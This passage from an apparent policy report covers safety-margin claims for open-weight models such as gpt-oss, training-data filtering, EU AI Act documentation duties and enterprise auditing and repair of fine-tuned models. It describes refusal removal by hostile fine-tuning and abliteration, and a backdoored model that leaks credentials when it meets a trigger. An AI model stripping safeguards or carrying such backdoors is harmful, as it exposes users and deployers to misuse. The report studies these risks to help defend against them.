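OpenAI could measure only the versions it made. The most dangerous version in D is at least as capable as any of those, and may be more capable. OpenAI calls its hacking results likely lower bounds. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why they might have fallen short of the maximum, including small and incomplete training sets and simple tools.

The claim therefore depends on the margin between the threshold and the score of the worst version OpenAI made. Suppose the threshold is 60 on some scale and that version scores 50. The ten-point margin allows for some error in estimating the real maximum, so the claim is still true if that maximum is 58 but false if it is 62.

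The altered model was probably only slightly below OpenAI's High threshold in biology. It scored about the same as o3 on SecureBio's tests, and METR describes o3 as close to that threshold. A month before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. The margin was wider in cybersecurity, where OpenAI considered even its best released models well below High.

Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the margin, because the company has not published the threshold. Buyers of AAA securities could look up their margin, which was the size of the tranches below. METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria, the only one of its six urgent recommendations that it counted as partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it had set internal biology thresholds in advance, but it didn't disclose them or its reasons for choosing them.

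The outside review is better evidence than OpenAI's word alone, but METR reviewed the method and did not repeat the experiment. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. In response, OpenAI added training data on finding errors in laboratory procedures and a new test with material that isn't available online. METR could propose only changes that would take at most 14 working days. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, OpenAI approved its published account, and it didn't assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

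### Harms that the ceiling leaves out

OpenAI's estimate covers biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI didn't retrain the model to look for a worst case in its third category of severe risk, AI that improves itself, because it considered gpt-oss far from that category's threshold. Most deployers have more ordinary worries, such as wrong medical advice, biased decisions and invented facts.

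The model card includes results on some of these, but only for the model as released. Without web access, gpt-oss-120b answered 78 per cent of the questions wrong in one test of factual knowledge and 49 per cent in a test of public facts about people. It did nearly as well as o3 on a test of health conversations, although OpenAI says the model is no substitute for a medical professional. A deployer that fine-tunes the model can't assume any of these figures still hold.

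A worst-case test could not easily fill this gap, because it estimates an upper limit on what a model can do. That limit is reassuring in biology, where the danger comes from too much capability. Medical advice is often dangerous because the model has too little knowledge or caution, so the clinic's supplier would need a guaranteed minimum. No developer can promise one for every modified version, because anyone can train a model to give terrible advice.

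OpenAI's claim also does not guarantee a minimum refusal rate. The company's altered version refused almost no unsafe requests, but the claim still held because it did not depend on refusals. A deployer would be wrong to read "below High after hostile modification" as "still refuses harmful requests after modification."

Even without modification, users can sometimes make gpt-oss break instructions from the company running it. In one test, the larger model resisted such attempts 78 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for OpenAI's closed o4-mini. OpenAI warns that instructions may therefore be a weaker defence against misuse in gpt-oss, and that some companies will have to add their own safeguards to match those around its hosted models.

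### When the claim expires

The weights of gpt-oss will never change, but what people can do with them will. Better training methods, better tools and new specialist data all raise the capability of the most dangerous version that a given budget can buy. If the margin at release was b, the estimate fell short of the true maximum by e, and that maximum rises by g a year, the claim remains true for this many years:

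t = (b − e) / g

The figures below are invented.

| Margin at release | Shortfall of the estimate | Yearly rise | How long the claim holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 2 points | 4 points | 2 years |
| 10 points | 2 points | 8 points | 1 year |
| 10 points | 6 points | 4 points | 1 year |
| 10 points | 12 points | Any | It was never true |

A deployer can't work out the expiry date because it doesn't know any of the three quantities. The developer could estimate the date and put it on the label, or repeat the test every year with current methods. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers test again whenever a model's training, tools or form of release changes materially, and periodically review whether to change the release threshold. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI,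 which develops the GLM family of open-weight models.

A new test can warn deployers that the safety margin has shrunk, but it can't restore the margin, because OpenAI can't reduce the capabilities of gpt-oss copies that people have already downloaded. If the safety claim failed, it would also fail for every model derived from gpt-oss at once, so it offers no protection against correlated failures.

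Age has a milder effect on OpenAI's other claim, that gpt-oss added little to what attackers could already obtain. As stronger open-weight models appear, attackers have less reason to choose an old one. Open models are also catching up with closed ones. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), AISI found that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

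### Removing dangerous material before training

A developer could widen the margin by ensuring the model never learns the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch. A filter searched the training text for terms linked to biological threats. The strict version discarded every document with at least two of these terms, about 8 per cent of the main collection. In a looser version, a second program reviewed some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training.

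Compared with an unfiltered model, the filtered models did much worse on the targeted topics and about as well on unrelated subjects. They also resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as defences added after training had withstood. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopaedia text, the filtered models still lacked the targeted knowledge, while the defences added after training quickly stopped working. Deployers need protection that survives ordinary fine-tuning in this way, although a medical company's training data would be closer to the filtered topics than an encyclopaedia is.

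The protection covers only what a model remembers. A filtered model could still answer dangerous questions when the researchers gave it a document containing the answer, as a search tool might. An added defence prevented this, but no combination of defences they tried worked when they both trained the model further and supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues argue that such a model gives little extra help to an attacker who could have found the same document by searching. They measured knowledge mainly with multiple-choice questions, so it is uncertain how much the filter would hinder someone attempting a real project.

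OpenAI had less success with a weaker measure, which was to filter harmful content out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halve the text from several biology-related sources. Once OpenAI had removed the refusals from both models, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had not had its biology text halved. Half of a very large collection may still be enough to learn from. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that filtering out a whole scientific field can work, but filtering does little to fix tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply. They leave open whether it can separate skills as closely related as attacking and defending computers.

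A release by the Chinese company Moonshot in October 2026 suggests how hard that separation is. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its new open-weight model. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the results were:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
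| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent of tasks, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. If a second attempt at each task were as likely to succeed as the first, the released model would solve 96 per cent of tasks within two attempts, more than the uncut version solved in one. Much of the skill needed to exploit a flaw is presumably ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve.

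Moonshot said it aimed to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. By its own figures it succeeded, since the uncut version would have beaten DeepSeek's model and the released one did not. But this only compares the model with its rivals. To create a buffer, the cuts would have to keep the model below the level at which serious harm becomes likely, even after someone retrained it. The 81 per cent score can't establish that, because it measures the model as released. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* come closer to having a real buffer, but it covers only one kind of knowledge, and the models are far smaller than Moonshot's.

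### Claims and checks in 2026

Casper and colleagues, writing in August 2026, knew of no leading open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer had reported testing the effects of hostile retraining before release. They add that there is no agreed standard way to run such tests, so two developers' results might not be comparable even if both published them.

The framework that Z.AI helped to write would make worst-case testing normal by treating it as a necessary step. It allows a full release only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for modified versions as well as the original. A developer that follows the framework and publishes its weights is therefore making a claim about every modified version. But the framework leaves the threshold to an overall judgement that includes how well society could withstand the harm, so a deployer could not check the claim against a number.

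Tse and colleagues cite Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 as an example of caution. Z.AI first had selected security partners test the model, then gave other users access through its servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This order gave the company a chance to find problems while it could still act on them.

Governments have begun to check some models independently. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 performed significantly below the most recent leading models. The news site TechInformed reports that K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a long simulated attack, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. GLM-5.2, which the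 agencies had considered the most capable open-weight model in June, completed 11.

K3 was thus well behind the closed models but well ahead of anything attackers could previously download. Wallace and colleagues had warned about this pattern, in which successive releases reach a dangerous level although each adds little. If each of ten developers truthfully reports that its model is only three points more capable than the last, the tenth model is 30 points above the starting point. Deployers and regulators therefore need to know the absolute ceiling as well as how the model compares with its rivals. AISI describes the growing hacking ability of open models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

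## The EU AI Act's rules on passing documentation down the chain

OpenAI chose what to publish about gpt-oss and did not disclose the biology threshold behind its main claim. Developers have less freedom in the European Union, where the AI Act requires anyone who markets a general-purpose model to give certain information to the firms that build on it. The Act puts heavier duties on firms that turn a model into a product for a sensitive use, such as deciding who gets a loan, but those duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

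### Providers and deployers

The Act defines "deployer" more narrowly than this report has so far. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, a deployer is an organisation or professional that uses an AI system. A provider develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. The clinic is therefore a deployer, and its supplier and the firm that trained the base model are both providers. Here, "model provider" means the firm that trained the base model, and "system provider" means the firm that sells a product built on it.

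A model is general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and can produce language, or make images or video from text.

### What a model provider has to hand over

Article 53 of the AI Act requires a model provider to keep two sets of documents. The first, which regulators can request, covers how the provider trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluation. The second goes to system providers, and must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act.

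The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the least that system providers must receive. The clinic's supplier would find answers there to only some of its questions:

| Question | On the list? |
|---|---|
| Which tasks is the model meant for, and which uses does its provider forbid? | Yes |
| How many weights does it have, and how long an input can it take? | Yes |
| Where did the training and testing data come from? | Yes |
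| How often did the model refuse harmful requests? | No |
| Which kinds of conversation weakened its refusals? | No |
| Did its refusals survive fine-tuning? | No |

A model provider could supply every listed item without giving any safety results. It may have to supply more under the general requirement, because a firm can hardly understand a model's limitations without knowing how it performed in tests. But the provider is also allowed to protect its trade secrets, so a system provider that asks for a particular refusal rate can't be sure of getting it.

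Article 53 exempts some model providers from giving system providers any documents. The exemption covers models released under a free and open-source licence if the weights and information on the model's design and use are public. The Commission explains that open models support research and are already transparent. A system provider can download the weights and run any test it likes, but it must pay for the testing itself.

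The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. Providers of these models must also try to provoke dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and to national authorities where appropriate. Annex XII does not require them to give any extra information to the firms that build on these models.

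### What the maker of a high-risk system has to establish

The Act treats AI as high-risk when organisations use it for certain sensitive purposes. These include credit assessment and employment, according to the National Law Review. Some AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, is also high-risk. A lender's credit assistant would normally be high-risk because of its purpose, and the clinic's assistant could be if it counted as a medical device.

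The boundaries of the high-risk category are still changing. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes draft guidance under which a tool that only refers a person to relevant data may escape the high-risk rules, while one that recommends a decision does not. Toys are among the regulated products, but lawmakers have narrowed the definition of a safety component. A function no longer makes a product high-risk automatically if it only assists the user and its failure would not endanger anyone's health or safety. That could leave some talking toys outside the high-risk rules, though probably not one that tells a child where to find knives.

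Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, works through the duties of a high-risk system provider and suggests how its suppliers could help with each. The main ones are:

| Subject | What the system provider must do | What a supplier could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Identify and reduce risks from intended use and foreseeable misuse | Risks it has found and the steps it took |
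| Data | Use relevant and representative data for training and testing | Contents, quality checks and known gaps |
| Performance | Achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and security | Average results, and what makes them worse |
| Records | Make the system log events automatically | Logs from a model it hosts |
| Use after release | Monitor the system and report serious incidents | Updates, new faults and incidents in other products |

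These duties concern the finished system, so a system provider can't meet them by forwarding a model card. Schnurr accepts that the provider can in principle test the system's performance without upstream help. Upstream test results can still help it find the cause of a weakness or notice one that its own tests missed. The Act makes the buyer responsible for checking even when the seller's documents are in order, as do the EU's rules for institutions that buy securitised loans.

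### What suppliers owe under Article 25

Article 25 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help the suppliers will give. A July 2026 amendment added AI models to the supplies the article lists. People who publish free and open-source tools are exempt, but providers of general-purpose models are not.

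A developer that publishes a model under an open licence may not have to provide documents under Article 53, yet Article 25 seems to require it to sign an agreement with every firm that builds a high-risk product on that model. Some of those firms will have downloaded the weights without the developer's knowledge. Schnurr would limit the Article 25 duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the system provider concerning the high-risk system.

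He also recommends that information pass along the existing chain of contracts. Suppose a recruitment product uses five models from different developers, and each developer relies on two data suppliers. The system provider would need 15 agreements to deal with all of them directly, but only five if each firm dealt just with its own suppliers. It would then not have to know who the data suppliers were.

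Passing documentation down the chain is cheaper, but information can get lost at every step, as it did with mortgages. If three firms each passed on half of the information they received, which is roughly the rate at which model cards shrink on Hugging Face, an eighth of the original would remain.

A different part of Article 25 applies when a firm gives a finished AI system a high-risk purpose. If a lender started using a general office chatbot to assess loan applicants, the lender would become the provider of a high-risk system, and the chatbot's original provider would have to cooperate. Under the amended text, cooperation includes supplying technical documentation, giving access for testing, and informing the lender about "known limitations and failure modes".

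Of the Act's documentation rules, this one comes closest to what a buyer needs, because it covers weaknesses the seller already knows about. But the original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and a cautious provider can do that in its standard terms.

Schnurr wants model providers and other suppliers to have a similar way out, unless their conduct shows that they knew of the high-risk use and accepted it. Large suppliers would benefit from this change, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the companies that gave support or input to the series that includes his paper. But his reason is sound, because a supplier can't reasonably help with a use it doesn't know about.

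### What applies in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules so that technical standards and guidance could be ready first. The dates below come from ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* and the European Commission.

| Rules | Date they apply from |
|---|---|
| Documents from model providers (Article 53) | 2 August 2025 |
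| Fines for model providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 53 for models marketed before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk duties and Article 25, for sensitive purposes such as credit | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties and Article 25, for regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A lender building a credit assistant today can therefore expect its base model's provider to supply the documents listed in Annex XII, unless the model is exempt or the provider has until 2027 to comply. The lender can't yet use Article 25 to demand more. Mayer Brown adds that the high-risk rules will cover systems already in service only if their design changes significantly after the new dates, so an assistant released in 2026 might be exempt from them for years.

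The Commission can now fine model providers, but CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies. The Office expects to continue these discussions and to use its formal powers when they fail.

### A third of the original computing

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a firm that fine-tunes a model becomes a model provider, with its own documentation duties, only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

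For most language models, a simple formula gives the approximate amount of computing:

operations = 6 × weights × training tokens

Training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens took 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or about 7.2 × 10^23 operations. A third of that is 2.4 × 10^23.

Suppose a firm fine-tunes all the weights on as much data as Fraser and colleagues used, which was 14,624 examples repeated five times. At 100 tokens per example, that is about 7.3 million tokens and 3.5 × 10^17 operations, or roughly one 700,000th of the threshold. Fine-tuning and the original training involve the same number of weights, so to reach the threshold the firm would have to train on a third as many tokens as the original developer did. That is 5 trillion tokens, or ten billion such examples repeated five times.

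If a firm can't find out or estimate the original figure, it may use a substitute, which is a third of 10^23 operations for a model without systemic risk. The firm in the example would still be below that number, having used about 1/95,000 as many operations.

The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much its safety changes. Training a small Llama model for one pass through harmless coding examples, for instance, removed most of its refusals. Because the threshold is only an indicator, a lawyer could argue that stripping the refusals from a very capable model changes its systemic risk significantly, however little computing it takes. The Commission's own summary makes that argument harder, since it describes firms as becoming providers specifically when they exceed the one-third threshold. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can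 settle what the Act means.

The Commission set the threshold high so that "the vast majority of developers" could build on existing models without an excessive burden. It expects few modifications to reach the threshold now, but more to do so as firms spend more on them. The burden could be large. If documenting the derivative in each of the roughly 320,000 parent-child pairs on Hugging Face took one working day, documenting them all would take about 1,450 years of work.

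A lower threshold would also have a limited effect on safety, because a firm that crosses it has to document only its own modification, including the new training data, and Annex XII does not require safety results. The clinic's supplier could meet these duties without testing its fine-tuned model.

### Documents that nobody has to update

Neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who has to document a modification below the threshold, according to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). If nobody updates the documents, they will still describe a model that firms further down the chain no longer use. Orrick notes that fine-tuning on new data can change a model's biases and risks.

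Orrick thinks the rules imply that the original model provider remains responsible. But the Act doesn't require a firm that fine-tunes a model to tell the original provider, so that provider may not know an update is needed. The firm may become responsible instead if it markets the modified model under its own name, because general EU product guidance suggests that this makes it the provider.

*General-purpose AI models*, from another law firm, CMS, expresses less concern. It treats a company that modestly fine-tunes a model for its own chatbot as a system provider with no added duties for the model, and advises the company to record why it stayed below the threshold. That would work tolerably well for a high-risk product once the postponed rules apply, because the company will have to document and test the whole system. But most products are not high-risk. When the European Commission prepared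 the Act, it estimated that 85 per cent of AI systems would face no requirements.

The gap matters most when one firm passes a fine-tuned model to another. Suppose one firm fine-tunes a model on medical text and a second firm builds a scheduling assistant on the result. The second firm may receive only the original model's documentation, which was accurate when written but doesn't show that the weights have since changed.

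Contracts could close part of the gap. Orrick suggests that model providers require customers to report modifications promptly, supply documentation, accept audits and pay the cost of updating the files. These terms suit a company that sells access to its model, but a developer that publishes weights can't easily impose them. A licence that restricts modification may no longer count as free and open-source, in which case the developer would lose its exemption.

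### Whether to regulate downstream developers

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, from the research organisation GovAI, starts from the same weakness. Rules for upstream developers can fail if someone else later makes the model more capable or removes its safeguards. The paper considers three responses:

- Lawmakers could put duties directly on downstream developers. But there are many of them, they vary widely and their number is growing fast, so such rules would be hard to enforce and could hold back innovation.
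- Lawmakers could make upstream developers reduce the risks of later modification, for instance by restricting which changes customers can make.
- They could clarify how the law on compensation for harm applies to downstream developers, or issue voluntary guidance.

GovAI's researchers expect duties on upstream developers to be necessary. They would add duties on downstream developers if those developers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

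Restrictions on modification are most practical when customers fine-tune on the provider's own computers. The provider can reject obviously harmful training data, but harmless data can also weaken the model's refusals, so the provider would need to test the finished model too. It can do neither once the weights are public. Duties aimed at unacceptable risk would also leave most of the clinic's problem unsolved, because a wrong dose for one child is very different from the cyberattacks and bioterrorism that GovAI's paper addresses.

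### When downstream duties reduce upstream effort

Rules that apply only downstream can even make products less safe. Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari show this in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), using a mathematical model of two firms. A general developer chooses how much to invest in a model's safety and performance. A specialist then improves the model for a particular use, and the two share the revenue on terms they agreed beforehand. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either firm or both.

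This simplified example uses invented numbers and leaves out performance. Each firm earns 4 for every unit of safety in the finished product, because customers pay more for a safer one. Adding e units costs a firm e², so each further unit costs more than the last. Without regulation, each firm adds two units, because adding more would cost it more than the extra safety earned.

| Minimum safety required | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
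|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| 3.5 in the product | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 14 | 1.75 |
| 3 in the base model, 6 in the product | 3 | 3 | 6 | 15 | 15 |

A minimum of 3.5 makes the product less safe than it was without the rule, even though the unregulated product already exceeds that minimum. The rule guarantees the developer that the specialist will make up any shortfall, so the developer saves money by doing nothing. When both firms face a demanding minimum, the product is safer and both earn more. Neither firm would have made the extra effort alone, because it would have paid the whole cost and received only half the benefit.

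The result holds only if both firms gain from a safer product, the developer foresees how the specialist will respond, and the regulator strictly enforces the minimum. It also requires safety to be a single quantity. That is hard to reconcile with a credit assistant that, after repair, refused more harmful requests but still cited applicants' religion or sex. The example also assumes that fine-tuning preserves the developer's work. If fine-tuning erased half of it, each unit would earn the developer 2 instead of 4, and the developer would add only one unit even without regulation.

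Despite these limits, the theory identifies a real risk in the EU's approach. From December 2027, the maker of a credit assistant will have to make it suitably accurate and robust, while the provider of an ordinary base model will still mainly have to supply documents. If regulators accept a low standard from the assistant's maker, the model provider may see less reason to exceed it. Providers of the largest models have to reduce systemic risks, but the problems of an ordinary credit assistant are unlikely to count as systemic.

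California puts its duties on the upstream developer. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about 140 times as many as it took to train the 8-billion-weight model. Developers must publish each model's intended uses and any general restrictions. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks and summarise their assessments of those risks. The law forbids materially false statements about such risks, which gives deployers some reason to trust a claim like OpenAI's ceiling for gpt-oss. A lender would learn nothing about religious discrimination from the law's disclosures, and a firm building on a small model would probably get no documents under it.

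### What the documents can and cannot support

Of the five conditions for safe reliance, the EU's rules help most with symmetric ignorance, because they require model providers to share some of what they know. From late 2027, some system providers will also have to share known failures. The rules help little with the condition about handling, because under the one-third guideline nearly every fine-tuned model keeps its old documents, however much its behaviour has changed.

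The duties for high-risk systems could help protect patients, since they require risk controls and human oversight. But the system provider has to build these safeguards, and a fine paid to the authorities doesn't compensate a patient who is harmed. The provider must also consider health, safety and fundamental rights, and a good record on one does not excuse a failure on another.

Products that share a base model may still fail in the same way. Schnurr suggests that suppliers should tell system providers about serious incidents in other products that use the same component, and that the industry should build a common incident database, as aviation has done. Then, if one lender's assistant began citing applicants' religion, other lenders using the same model could check their own assistants before an applicant complained.

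## Enterprise checks, repairs and certificates at the point of deployment

EU law lets the makers of most fine-tuned products decide how to check them. Suppose the clinic's supplier finds a medical model on Hugging Face that a stranger has fine-tuned without publishing the data or the settings. The supplier can ship the model as it is, block it, or patch it before shipping.

In October 2026, Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA published *Risk Management for Open-Weight Models in Enterprise*, a guide for companies in this position. Writing for Microsoft, Scovetta (2026) describes it in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* as a shared list of risks with tests and controls.

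### Thirty risks and who controls them

*With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the guidance sorts 30 types of risk into five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias. Presumably, the credit assistant that cited applicants' religion would fall under bias, and a doctor's trust in a guessed dose would fall under interaction.

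Microsoft and NVIDIA stress that rented and downloaded models differ in who supplies the controls, and they don't regard open weights as dangerous in themselves. A company that rents a model often gets the provider's filters and monitoring, while one that downloads a model may get only files. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, lists the responsibilities a company takes on when it downloads a model, including access controls, monitoring, safeguards against inappropriate content and compliance with privacy law.

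The guidance comes with a set of tests called Model Risk Bench. IT之家's *助力AI管控* (2026) describes the intended procedure, in which a company compares models, measures their weaknesses, trains the chosen one further to reduce them, and then measures it again. Some of the 30 risks had no public test, so the data company Scale AI built new tests, as *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) explains. A deployer can therefore use the list of risks to spot any that its existing test results don't cover.

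NVIDIA, one of the largest upstream developers, also publishes advice on auditing a model. The advice includes reviewing the model card and testing for leaks, bias, unsafe answers and changes in behaviour after customisation. NVIDIA therefore expects deployers to test the model as well as read its label.

### What a signature proves

Microsoft and NVIDIA want companies to "establish provenance before behavior", which means confirming where a model came from before testing what it does. The usual tool is a cryptographic signature.

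The publisher computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, from the model file and signs it with a secret key. The buyer computes the hash of the file it received and uses the publisher's public key to check it against the signature. If anyone has changed even one weight since the publisher signed the file, the hashes will not match.

When somebody fine-tunes or compresses a model, the original model card can stay with it, but the original signature no longer matches the weights. The buyer therefore at least learns that the file is not the one the publisher tested.

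A model's signature proves only which file the buyer received. A publisher can put a valid signature on a dangerous model. The security company ProjectDiscovery showed how cheaply someone could make such a model. Its researchers used an open base model, a public dataset and a rented processor to hide a backdoor in a small model, which leaked a project's credentials when it encountered the trigger.

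Testing is a poor way to find such a trigger. If the trigger were four words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be 10^16 possible phrases. Whoever planted the backdoor would already know the right one, but a tester who tried a million a day would need about 27 million years to try them all.

Publishers could also sign a provenance record that names the parent model, the training data and each later modification. This would help fill in the ancestry missing on Hugging Face, although a signed record can still be false. Many models have no signature at all, and Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk. The stranger's medical model would probably need such an entry. The supplier could reduce the risk by doing its own fine-tuning on a signed base model.

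### An audit of 14 small models

If the supplier still wants the stranger's model, it has to test that model. Chansu Han and Takeshi Takahashi, of Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), study this decision in *Safety Direction Adapter*.

The tests covered 14 models from two families, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, on 15 public benchmarks. Two of the 14 were the original chat models, which served as baselines. The benchmarks measured resistance to harmful requests and to requests for hacking help, willingness to answer harmless requests, and general knowledge and reasoning. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

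The table shows how six of the models compare with the original chat model in their family, in points.

| Model | Harmful requests | Hacking requests | Harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, never trained as a chat model | −17.5 | −34.5 | +3.5 | −13.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO (Llama) | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| Abliterated (Llama) | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
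| Vikhr-Instruct (Llama) | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| Sushi-Coder (Qwen) | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC (Qwen) | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 | −0.6 |

On average, the eight Llama models scored 4.9 points lower than the original on harmful requests. That average includes the plain Llama model, which had no safety training to lose. The average drop is 3.1 points without that model, and 1.25 points if Aegis-SFT-DPO is also excluded.

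On harmful requests, the four Qwen fine-tunes scored 0.7 points higher than their original on average, but one lost 13.5 points and another gained 18.5. The model with the large gain also became much less willing to answer harmless requests. All four scored lower on harmless requests, by 20.1 points on average, so a buyer who looked only at the results for harmful requests would miss the family's main problem.

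A model is usually called "abliterated" when somebody has deliberately removed its refusals. Yet the abliterated model scored less than two points below the original on harmful requests, so a small drop in any model's score is hard to accept as reassurance. The original scored only 55.8, so its refusals were already fairly weak. Han and Takahashi also ran every model with a standing instruction to refuse unsafe requests, which may have restored some refusals.

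The marking was also noisy, as the three AI judges who voted on each answer agreed unanimously on only 22.4 per cent. The averages are a poor guide to Hugging Face as a whole, because the researchers chose well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones. The wide spread is the more useful finding. It persisted among models whose cards had safety notes, and Han and Takahashi consider those notes a poor basis for predicting which models a patch will help.

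### Strengthening the signal for harm

Their patch relies on the original chat model still being available. They give it harmful and harmless prompts, record its activations at the end of each prompt, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is a direction, v, that roughly represents harm. The patch then changes selected weights, W, in each layer:

patched weights = W + λ × v(vᵀW)

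The added term strengthens the part of a layer's output that points along v. If that part is 5 in the original model and λ is 0.2, the patch raises it to 6 and leaves the rest of the output unchanged. The same term is added to every fine-tuned model in the family, with no further training. Finding v takes one or two minutes on a single processor.

The next table shows the average change after patching, in points, including tests on two groups of larger models.

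| Models patched | Harmful requests | Hacking requests | Harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Llama, 1 billion weights | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Four Qwen, 1.7 billion | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| Four Llama, 8 billion | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
| Four Qwen, 27 billion | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

On harmful requests, the small Llama models ended up better than the original chat model, averaging 59.3 against 55.8. But refusals of harmless requests also increased, especially in the larger models, and lost knowledge mostly did not return.

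The table below shows the effect of fine-tuning, and then of the patch, on the average of the four scores for three of the small models.

| Model | Change from fine-tuning | Further change from the patch | Reasonable next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vikhr-Instruct | +3.0 | −1.8 | Leave it unpatched and test it for the intended use |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.3 | +6.5 | Patch and retest, or block |
| Sushi-Coder | −13.8 | +0.1 | Block |

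A hospital and a games company would weigh the four scores differently, so each should set a minimum for every score that matters to it.

RESTA, one of the repairs tried on the lending models, gave the small Llama models the same overall gain as the new patch. It improved their resistance to harmful requests by 5.9 points, less than the patch did, but made them slightly more willing to answer harmless requests. SafetyLock, another method, improved resistance by 5.8 points but reduced willingness to answer harmless requests by 13.8 points.

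There are good reasons not to apply the patch without testing it. Han and Takahashi used some of each benchmark's questions to find the direction and the rest to test it, so the gains may be smaller on unfamiliar questions. They did not test attacks designed to defeat the patch. When they counted only one judge's marks, the apparent safety gain sometimes became a loss. They would accept an untested patch only where little is at stake, or as a stopgap until an audit. Someone could also reverse the patch's sign to weaken refusals.

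### Hardening a model for $186

A deployer with a clear idea of its risks can train the model against them directly. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) reports such training for NVIDIA's open Nemotron models. Scale sells this training and announced the results as a partner of NVIDIA, so it has an interest in showing that open models need hardening and that hardening works.

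One of its tests measures profiling, in which a model sorts people by traits such as religion or national origin, sometimes after guessing those traits. The test contains 260 improper requests, each paired with a lawful version of the same task. Nemotron 3.5 Bolt declined 8 per cent of the improper requests before training and 59 per cent afterwards. It completed 99.8 per cent of the lawful versions, so it had not simply learned to refuse. In tenant screening and enforcement, which the training data did not cover, it declined 54 per cent of the improper requests.

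The training run used about $186 of computing, a small sum for a lender worried about discrimination, but this excludes the cost of building the test and employing people who can run the training. The hardened model still failed to decline about four in ten improper requests, so a lender could not rely on it alone.

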